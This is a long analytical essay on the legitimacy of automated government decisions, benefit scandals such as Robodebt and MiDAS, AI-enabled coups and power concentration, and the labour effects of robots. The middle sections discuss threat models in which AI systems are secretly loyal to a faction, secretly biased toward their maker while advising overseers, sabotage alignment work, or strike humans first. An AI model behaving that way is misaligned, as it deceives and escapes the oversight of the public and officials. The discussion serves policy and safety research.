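Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* sets out what using power properly requires. Rules should limit power to what its purpose requires. People should know the rules in advance, and officials should apply them consistently. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. Somebody must be able to hold the powerful to these standards and replace them if they fail.

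Authority is a separate requirement, and Lazar thinks it comes from democratic authorisation. He thinks the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what users may post, follows excellent procedures and often reaches reasonable results, but lacks authority to govern because the company created it by its own decision.

Both requirements depend on the public being able to check that the powerful have met them. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter wardens at random but keeps no record of its choices. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. The stranger may be a warden but cannot prove it, so the resident has no reason to obey. Similarly, a government that uses software to make decisions must be able to show what rules the software applied, what data it used and who authorised it.

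Lazar therefore thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the person who was refused. This makes the duty easier to meet, because an agency can usually explain its system as a whole instead of every decision. It also means an agency could give secret information to elected representatives when publishing it would help people cheat.

AI makes such checks more important because it lets a few people affect many decisions. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind it could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done this without going through legislatures and courts.

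Software can also make disobedience impossible. In Lazar's imaginary online world, Pre-Emptopolis, users cannot steal or send forbidden messages because the designers have removed those options. Ordinary laws have to be public because people cannot obey a law they don't know about. Knowing the law also lets people criticise it or break it in protest. The designers of Pre-Emptopolis could enforce their rules without publishing them.

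### Treating like cases alike

Consistency is one of the clearest advantages of software, but it depends on which cases count as alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) imagine a mortgage lender whose software accurately predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another has the same risk of default but has faced no such disadvantage. The software treats them identically, as the lender intends.

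Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this is unfair even as a procedure, because the software ignores a relevant difference between the applicants. They want a human to consider whether unjust circumstances explain the mother's risk score, and whether she should get a more lenient rate. If the lender is unsure how far injustice has affected her, it should give her the benefit of the doubt while it finds out more.

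Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask much more of a procedure than Lazar does. A lender could publish its rule, apply it without error and hear every appeal, and still fail their test. They object partly to an unequal society, and a lenient rate would not give the mother childcare. They accept that some readers may not consider such caution part of procedural justice, but think lenders should exercise it anyway.

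### How far these writers rank procedure first

None of these arguments shows that an unexplained decision is worse than losing a job. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explicitly put legitimacy ahead of questions about how a system treats different groups, not ahead of economic displacement. Lazar treats procedure and authority as normally necessary but allows that a sufficiently important aim can override them. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that people often give just outcomes more weight than just procedures. Danaher wants to weigh procedure against results, and mentions unemployment only because some economists had suggested that workers could stay employable by teaming up with computers.

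In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor list discrimination, job losses in particular occupations and concentration of power together as systemic risks. They think these risks matter far more than AI catastrophes if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they don't rank unaccountable decisions above job loss.

The word "legitimacy" can also make the writers seem to agree more than they do. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often use the term without engaging with the political philosophy behind it. Some critics mean that the public accepts an institution. Others mean that the institution has a right to decide, which even a popular government could lack.

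The argument for urgency is mainly about timing. Mass economic irrelevance is still a forecast, whereas governments have already used automated systems to take money unlawfully from hundreds of thousands of people.

### Three benefit scandals

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to find people who had earned too much while receiving benefits. The scheme averaged each person's yearly income from tax records over every fortnight of the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme would calculate an income of A$500 for every fortnight, including those when the student earned nothing, and the government could demand money back. The student would then have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

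In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Averaging alone could not lawfully prove a debt, so every demand that relied only on it was invalid, even if the amount was right. Counting only the wrong amounts would therefore understate the failure. Lazar uses the case to show why agencies must reveal the rules their software applies.

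Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits between 2013 and 2015. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, so people appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. It then sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could record them as frauds without any official looking at the case. Michigan demanded the money back with interest and penalties of up to four times the original sum, and took some of it from wages and tax refunds.

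Michigan accused about 40,000 people of fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the decisions that the system had made without human involvement, it found that 93% were wrong. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could also sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used machine learning to choose which claims officials should check for fraud. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) reports that the system treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk, and that the authority concentrated enforcement on immigrant communities. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families, disproportionately from ethnic minorities.

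False accusations were so ruinous because of how officials interpreted the law, not because of the algorithm. Officials took it to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare bill, must repay the whole year's allowance, so many families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The inquiry did not produce an overall error rate that could be compared with Michigan's.

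Robodebt and MiDAS mainly applied rules that people had written, so the opacity of machine learning cannot explain their failures. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could see the flaw. The cases are therefore weaker evidence for Danaher's second premise, but they strengthen Lazar's point about authority, since officials used a rule they had no right to apply. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make a similar observation about older software. In Britain, faulty accounting software led courts to convict hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years. In all these cases, computers increased the harm by letting an institution repeat one mistake thousands of times while employing few people who might notice it.

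### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued. The grants were worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then led by Elon Musk, had used ChatGPT to identify projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that they labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI.

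Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that no statute authorised them (Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026)). She found that DOGE had made decisions that only the Endowment had the power to make. The review did not resemble the Endowment's ordinary procedure, according to *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026).

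The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon rejected this defence because the government had chosen ChatGPT as its instrument. Even with a more accurate chatbot, the cancellations would have been unlawful because DOGE lacked the authority to make them.

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes the "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, under which the State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 revoked visas in the policy's first month and a half. The students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not explain how it used the tool, so the public could not tell how many decisions depended on AI or how many were mistaken.

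### Whether opacity makes a decision illegitimate

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher connects opacity to illegitimacy too directly. In Volkov's view, opaque government is illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' duties to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so critics need some other reason to call rule by algorithms illegitimate.

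The objection is strongest against a system that governs by itself. In the benefit scandals and the grants case, officials chose the software and acted on its output, but they still had their duties. McMahon's ruling applies this reasoning to ChatGPT. Volkov's point still matters for Danaher because it suggests that the wrong is what opacity allows officials to do, not opacity itself.

People also accept some things they do not understand. A patient would reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works to a well-explained one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine has unusual safeguards. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust doctors, who want them to recover. An agency that predicts crime may have no reliable way to test its predictions, because sending more police to an area changes how many crimes they record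 there. And claimants have less reason to trust a welfare agency that is trying to cut spending, because its aims differ from theirs.

### Whether machines could decide better

Automation may improve procedure as well as results. Officials can treat identical cases differently because they are tired, prejudiced or new to the job. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also describe a study of American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens but rarely explained why. To use machine learning instead, the authorities would have had to state exactly what they wanted to predict, and the public could then have debated that choice.

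Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* goes further and argues that some traditional rights may have to give way as machines improve. These include the rights to have an authorised person make the decision and to have that person consider the individual case. Suppose software decides 95 benefit claims out of 100 correctly, but officials who can overrule it reduce the figure to 90. Insisting on human discretion would give five more claimants the wrong decision. The article describes a choice between the risk that humans will treat people in the same situation differently and the risk that machines will overlook relevant differences between people. It suggests that the law should focus less on individual discretion and more on how agencies buy and test their systems.

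Better testing would probably have stopped MiDAS, and on these figures letting officials overrule the software at will would be a mistake. But the five claimants whose cases the software gets wrong still need a remedy. An agency can let the software make most decisions and have people examine appeals that bring new evidence, such as the missing fact about the amputee. Accuracy also doesn't settle which rule the software should apply. Robodebt applied its averaging rule extremely consistently, but the rule was unlawful.

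Lazar thinks current technology can provide the explanations he has in mind. Officials can justify a decision by showing what procedure they followed and what evidence they used, without revealing their private thoughts. An agency could justify its software's decisions in the same way. If AI systems become better than officials at giving accurate explanations, this argument would support using AI systems more.

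### What EU law requires

The European Union's main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to face decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company or government can still use such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly agreed. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

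Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR also creates a right to an explanation, and Lazar called such a right "possibly spurious". The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what to disclose. The court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

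The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used for benefits, credit, hiring and criminal justice. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate, override or stop them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the final choice. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these provisions, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring. Until those rules apply, people must rely mainly on the GDPR.

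The AI Act would probably not cover another Robodebt. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion, but Article 22 gives less protection when an official takes a real part in the decision.

### What a right of appeal is worth

A right to an explanation may also leave people more dependent on the state. One popular method is to tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that tells parents they can keep their child if they move house or stop drinking. The parents then know how to keep their child, but they cannot tell whether the demand is reasonable, and with so much at stake they have to obey. Pamuk prefers a public justification of the whole system, including who benefits and who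 loses, so that citizens can challenge the policy together.

The history of Robodebt supports her. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal found that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court test case brought by a legal aid service. Dutch parents fared worse on appeal, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019.

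Rights like these might do little to protect people who lose their bargaining power along with their jobs, since they could not strike and few could afford a lawyer. Yet most victims of the benefit scandals had little bargaining power to begin with, and they eventually won large sums with help from legal aid, class actions, journalists and members of parliament. Weak claimants can therefore win if independent institutions take up their case.

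Those institutions belonged to countries where most adults still worked and paid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues would expect governments to respond less to such pressure once they no longer needed the public's work. Lazar's standards describe how a government ought to behave, but they give it no further reason to comply. Even the humanities scholars, who had national associations to sue for them, waited more than a year for a ruling. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, as Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports. A claimant with no wages or savings might not be able to wait that long, and would have no remedy against a government that ignored its courts.

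## The argument that illegal seizures of power are the greater danger

Courts can protect people without wages only while the government obeys court rulings. Some writers therefore worry more about whether the powerful keep to the rules that limit them than about how fast work disappears or how badly a welfare office uses its software. They think people whose work nobody needs could still live well under the law, unless somebody uses AI to break it.

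### Living on property among stronger machines

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared life among superior machines to retirement abroad. People who move abroad for work want their skills to be in demand there. Retirees have no skills to sell, so they look for friends, low prices and safety from theft and violence. They would not prefer a country whose people were stupid and sickly, and they would hardly care how the locals answered surveys about values.

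Hanson wrote this after most of his students said they wanted future robots to be weak and low in status, and after a workshop where most of the experts thought robots must have the right values. He thought it mattered more that people and robots share a law both can accept. Once machines far surpass people, he argued, people could live on their property as long as the machines respect it. In such a rich economy, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable but not central place. So he expects something close to relative disempowerment but does not consider it a disaster.

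Hanson's argument needs a reason for much stronger machines to obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post responding to Hanson, starts by comparing the gains from theft with its costs. Suppose a family grows $10,000 worth of food a year on a field that a machine could use to earn $100,000. If seizing the field costs $20,000, the machine profits by stealing it. Hanson's answer depends on the machines using the same law among themselves. A machine that stole the field would then alarm every other owner, and their response could cost it far more than the field is worth. But a legal system can protect its members and exclude outsiders. European settlers in North America enforced land titles against one another while taking land from the people who already lived there.

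Salib and Goldstein (2026) think current law would push people and AI systems into conflict, because each side would gain by disabling the other first. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the opponent with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to war. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some of the rights companies have, including rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides could trade. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace, a side that expects the other to stay peaceful gets 5 by doing the same and 4 by attacking.

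In this example, trade prevents war only if it is worth more than 1 to the AI systems too. That could be difficult if people become economically irrelevant, because they would have little work to offer and would need to trade something else, such as the use of their land.

The writer David Brin raised a different objection in a comment on Hanson's post. He argued that for most of the past 6,000 years, elites used their power to rig markets and courts in their favour. A shared law would therefore protect people only if it also stopped anyone from centralising power. Brin was thinking mainly of AI systems, but people could centralise power too.

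### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguished military coups, in which officers take power by force, from executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

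Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, most of them outside mature democracies. One reason is that a coup needs many people to cooperate. A dictator cannot personally collect the taxes and hold all the guns. Cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson told AXRP that soldiers who had taken power in Ghana eventually handed it back, because people throughout society were unhappy with how they governed and the country could not run well without those people's cooperation.

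AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally. An AI company's managers could build systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to the managers. Or a few people could keep much stronger AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre their opponents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said he sees a sharp change at the point where AI can replace people entirely. As long as AI only assists soldiers, a leader still has to persuade them.

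This makes the argument about coups partly about jobs. Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part and workers can win a strike, both because nobody else can do their work. In the military coup Davidson describes, people go on strike afterwards, but AI systems and robots take over their jobs. Economic displacement would help the coup succeed and then help the new rulers stay in power.

The most important step in an illegal seizure of power, replacing soldiers with robots that obey the president, might itself be legal. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and Davidson thinks such a robot army would violate its spirit. But he told AXRP that he could not be confident its text forbids one, because it was not written with robots in mind. A president might therefore give no clearly illegal order until there were no soldiers left to refuse it. People who worry mainly about illegal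 seizures of power therefore have reason to want new rules before armies automate, such as a requirement that military AI refuse unlawful orders.

### The one-in-ten estimate

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI. He called the number "very made up" but explained his reasoning to AXRP. He thinks a very small number of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI, and that either the government will take control of it or it will stay with chief executives who face few effective checks. He also expects these executives to want somewhat more influence, and cites Elon Musk, who changed the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote political views he likes.

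Two further steps are less likely. Somebody would have to attempt something egregious, such as building secretly loyal AI, and the attempt would have to work. Davidson suggested a 40% probability for each step, or 16% for both, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a head of state could stage the coup. If each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 19%.

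The host of The Cognitive Revolution summarised another of Davidson's estimates as about 10% over 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. On these figures, AI would account for most of the risk. But nobody has yet tried to overthrow a government with an AI workforce, so past coups cannot show how often the new steps would succeed. Davidson himself notes that a company could find it very hard to make all of an automated military's AI systems secretly loyal to one group, because the military might use hundreds of different systems, with contractors and security staff checking them.

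He ranks coups as the second most important danger of AI, after takeover by misaligned AI. But he thinks additional effort would do more good on preventing coups than on preventing takeover, because so few people work on coups. He ranks both above terrorism with AI-designed germs. Very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them will control powerful AI. He also finds it easy to imagine a dictator with loyal AI staying in power for a very long time.

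### Why Davidson ranks slow change lower

Davidson ranks gradual disempowerment lower partly because he thinks its convincing versions are cases of misaligned AI or concentrated human power, as he made clear in his exchange with Kulveit. He accepts that competition could concentrate power without a plot, by stripping most people of influence while the few who own AI companies keep theirs. But he thinks a coup would concentrate power even further.

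Davidson's ranking also depends on how quickly each danger would develop. A coup or an AI takeover might be nearly complete before most people understood it, and powerful people or machines would be working to make it succeed. People could respond to a slower danger later, with better knowledge and better AI than they have now, so he concludes that most of the work on it can wait.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. A purely gradual loss of control requires AI systems that don't seek power but keep serving people poorly for years. During those years, millions of AI researchers could be working on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. He thinks they would probably either fix it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

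One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that knowing how to fix the fault may not be enough. Suppose a well-aligned AI manager costs a firm $130,000 a year, while a less reliable one that performs as well in daily business costs $100,000. Firms that buy the well-aligned manager may lose customers to firms that buy the cheaper one. Competition could then keep the less reliable manager in use even though the fault can be fixed, much as factories polluted rivers long after engineers knew how to clean the waste water.

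### Whether people would still be able to respond

Extra time helps only if people can still use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same check on rulers as Davidson, but think lawful governments could remove it for ordinary reasons. Rival states may automate their armies first, AI may cost less than officials in the long run, and AI systems do not take bribes or build their own power bases.

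Suppose a country replaces a tenth of its original police and soldiers with machines every year. No single year's change looks like a seizure of power, and the public has a decade to react. After five years, only half the original force is left to refuse an order, and after ten years nobody is. Davidson's reassurance therefore depends on public concern growing quickly, while most of the force is still human. If most people start to worry only in year nine, most of the force will already have been replaced.

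If officials merely approved what AI had decided, as Kulveit fears, they would also lose control of the law. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians would still vote on laws but might rely on AI to suggest and draft them and to explain what existing law means. An oversight board could question an official about a decision but might need more AI to examine one that AI had made. On this account, even a president who obeyed the law and won every election could have little real control.

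Davidson argued that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders in time, but the co-author objected that some leaders might knowingly accept the loss of control. A leader could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards, and each leader who did this would put pressure on the others to do the same. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson replied that a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that kept representing the leader's interests, so a real loss of control would still require misaligned AI. The co-author disagreed, because people who value short-term gains may choose to give up control even when they could keep it.

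Another participant pointed out that economic irrelevance would make other disasters worse. Most very bad governments have not starved or killed a large fraction of their people, perhaps because they needed them. One terrible exception was the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Still, if being needed gives people even partial protection, a coup would be more dangerous in a country that had already automated most of its work.

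### Concentrated power without a coup

Rose Hadshar co-wrote the report on coups, but she thinks a few people could gain almost as much power without staging one. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she describes three forces that could strengthen one another. People may deliberately seize power. Automation may make a few companies or countries so rich that they can bypass existing institutions. And most people may become unable to understand what is happening and organise against it, because AI moves too fast or the powerful control what information reaches them.

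Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's AI models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner could seize the council outright but don't need to.

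This story involves a procedural failure, even though no soldiers appear in it. Apex's systems are secretly biased towards Apex, and they advise the body that is supposed to oversee it. A rule against such conflicts of interest, or independent testing of the systems, might prevent the outcome even if nobody could stop the job losses.

Elections could also continue without giving voters much influence. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar imagined party insiders choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody would have a job, so candidates would compete by promising bigger state payments. Voters would be content because they were getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. This scenario is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's reliance on votes, because redistribution could work as they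 expect and voters might still have no say over anything except the size of their payments.

One objection is that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from such an arrangement and so should be able to prevent it. Hadshar agrees that this is a reason for hope, but she worries that AI could move faster than courts and legislatures, that wars and unemployment could distract the public, and that many rich people might not resist because their capital would earn high returns. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power may stay distributed if rival developers keep up with the leader and competition gives consumers access to good AI.

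Hadshar told Qureshi that, if she had to choose, she would worry more about people deliberately seeking power than about economic forces alone. In *New 80k problem profile*, she notes that others who study the problem disagree about this, and she calls her account a "waymarker" rather than a consensus. The disagreement affects policy. Stricter government control of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but could make it easier for a president. Hadshar therefore leans towards measures that would help in either case, such as giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI.

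### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence directly by tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would track changes in the complexity of laws, how heavily police and armies rely on AI, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

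Most of these numbers could rise without persuading Davidson. He expects AI to make most decisions eventually and thinks this could be good for people if the AI serves them well. He asked for concrete cases in which competition would push firms or states to do something harmful, such as stop producing food, and for analysis of how strong that pressure would be. He also wanted a believable account of how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power against their will.

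The warning signs for Davidson's own argument would appear before any coup. He told 80,000 Hours that the risk grows if AI takes over AI research, if one developer gets far ahead of the others, and if companies keep their capabilities and internal risks secret. The risk would fall if companies automated one team at a time and kept people in charge of each. Hadshar looks at similar signs, and told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, which it has not.

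A better test would be a country that automated most of its civil service and army without any leader breaking the law. If its government went on responding to voters as before, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look weaker. If policy drifted away from what both voters and ministers wanted, Davidson would have to explain how the ministers had lost control. If policy increasingly favoured the company that supplied the software, Hadshar's account would fit best.

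## What earlier automation did to the demand for labour

Factories and offices have been replacing workers with machines for two centuries, and their history is evidence about whether employers want less human work once machines can do people's tasks. This question comes earlier in the argument than the automation of armies and civil services, which no country has yet carried out.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

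Economists often study this question with a framework that Daron Acemoglu of MIT developed with Restrepo. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. It also lowers costs, so customers can buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that remain. And new tasks may appear that people do better than machines. At a given wage, the change in labour demand is roughly

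productivity effect + new-task effect − displacement effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) gives the displacement effect as the share of tasks that machines newly take over, divided by the share people did before. Suppose an economy has 100 equally costly tasks and an output of 100. People do 60 of the tasks and earn 60 in wages. Machines then take over six of these tasks, so the displacement effect is 6/60, or 10%. If the machines do the six tasks 30% more cheaply, total costs fall by 6% × 30%, and the productivity effect is about 1.8%. Meanwhile, two old machine tasks become obsolete, and two new tasks that people do better replace them, which adds 2/60, or 3.3%. The sum is

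1.8% + 3.3% − 10% = −4.9%,

so total wages fall from 60 to about 57, even though the economy produces more. Five new tasks instead of two would have kept wages at about 60. Much cheaper machines could also have done so, if they had raised output by nearly 7%. The worst machines for workers are therefore those that are only slightly cheaper than people, because they displace just as many workers but create little extra demand.

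The full framework also allows for spending to move between industries. If cars become cheaper and customers spend the savings in restaurants, which employ many people for each dollar of sales, labour demand rises further.

In a 2019 article, *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the framework to estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to about 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, so the estimates could also reflect other influences on pay, such as weaker unions.

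### Robots in the United States

Industrial robots are a good test because they replace people directly. They weld, paint, assemble and pack without an operator, and firms can reprogram them for other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied their effects between 1990 and 2007 in 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work.

Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If carmakers across the country add 50 robots per thousand workers, a zone with a tenth of its workers in car plants has an exposure of five robots per thousand, and a zone with no industry that uses robots has an exposure of zero. American firms might also buy robots for reasons that affect jobs in other ways, such as a labour dispute. To isolate the effect of better technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the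 spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, where adoption was further ahead.

One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs per robot, although Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of only about three people. The other jobs were lost at local businesses, because workers who had lost their jobs or taken pay cuts spent less on shopping, building work and personal services.

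The national loss should be smaller, because robots in one area make goods cheaper everywhere and shareholders across the country receive the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model that allows for both effects and estimated a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total, with wages 0.42% lower. They advise more caution about this estimate than about the local one, since it depends on assumptions such as a 30% cost saving from each robot.

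The areas later most exposed to robots had not done unusually badly between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that robots were simply installed in places already in decline. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller, but the effect on wages was about 40% larger. They suggest that some people may have found work again as wages fell. If so, employment figures alone would understate the harm.

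Measured by the same kind of local comparison, competition from Chinese imports reduced employment in these areas about two and a half times as much as robots did.

### Robots in Germany

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of robots on total employment in Germany, even though Germany used many more robots per worker than the United States. The study applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. For each robot, manufacturing lost about 1.7 jobs and other industries gained about two. These estimates are imprecise. They are consistent with a net loss of up to four jobs per robot, but not with the loss of six found in the American zones.

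This was partly because German manufacturers rarely sacked the workers whose tasks they automated. Many of these workers moved to new tasks in the same plant, which were often better paid and less routine. Because there were no mass layoffs, local shops and restaurants did not lose many customers. Manufacturers also bought more services from other firms, including computing, cleaning and security, and most of the new jobs were in these business services.

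Young people bore most of the loss, because manufacturers hired fewer of them. More of them went to university instead of training for a trade, so some may have ended up better off. Workers who had to leave their plants lost much of their earnings and did not easily recover. Dauth and colleagues also found that manufacturing losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Protection for people who already had jobs therefore seems to have helped them but somewhat harmed people looking for their first job.

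*German Robots*, an earlier version of the research by Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, put the total loss at roughly 275,000 manufacturing jobs, nearly a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment over those twenty years. Another early version, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), reported that productivity rose while wages and the labour share fell, but the 2021 paper found almost no effect on average wages.

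Wider comparisons also tend to find no overall loss of jobs. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers fared worse. The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) highlights a European Commission working paper that associates each additional robot in the European Union with five more jobs between 1995 and 2015. But a growing industry may buy robots and hire people at the same time, so this does not show that the robots created the jobs.

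These studies agree more about factories than about whole economies. Robots reduced manufacturing employment in both the United States and Germany, but German workers could find other jobs. AI could make that harder, because it can do some of the office work that expanded in Germany as factories automated. Robots also make up a very small share of firms' equipment spending, so even an accurate estimate of their effects may not apply to a technology that spreads through every industry at once.

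### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The strongest evidence that new tasks can replace old ones comes from the American census. People describe their jobs in their own words, and Census Bureau staff classify the answers with an index of tens of thousands of job titles. If enough people give a title that fits no existing entry, the Bureau adds it. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000.

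*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of occupations, leaving out titles that were only new names for old jobs. It estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in jobs whose titles were added since 1940. The figure was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

This estimate is rough because the Bureau does not record how many people hold each title. Suppose an occupation has a million workers and 100 titles, 60 of them new. Autor and colleagues would assign 600,000 workers to the new titles, even if most of the million did older jobs. When they checked the method against individual answers from the 1940 census, they found that occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional.

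A new title also does not always mean a new activity. "Fingernail technician" entered the index in 2000, but people had paid for manicures long before. Many new titles describe new specialists in an existing trade, such as electricians who install solar panels. The 60% figure is therefore a better measure of how much the content of work has changed than of how many jobs would otherwise be missing.

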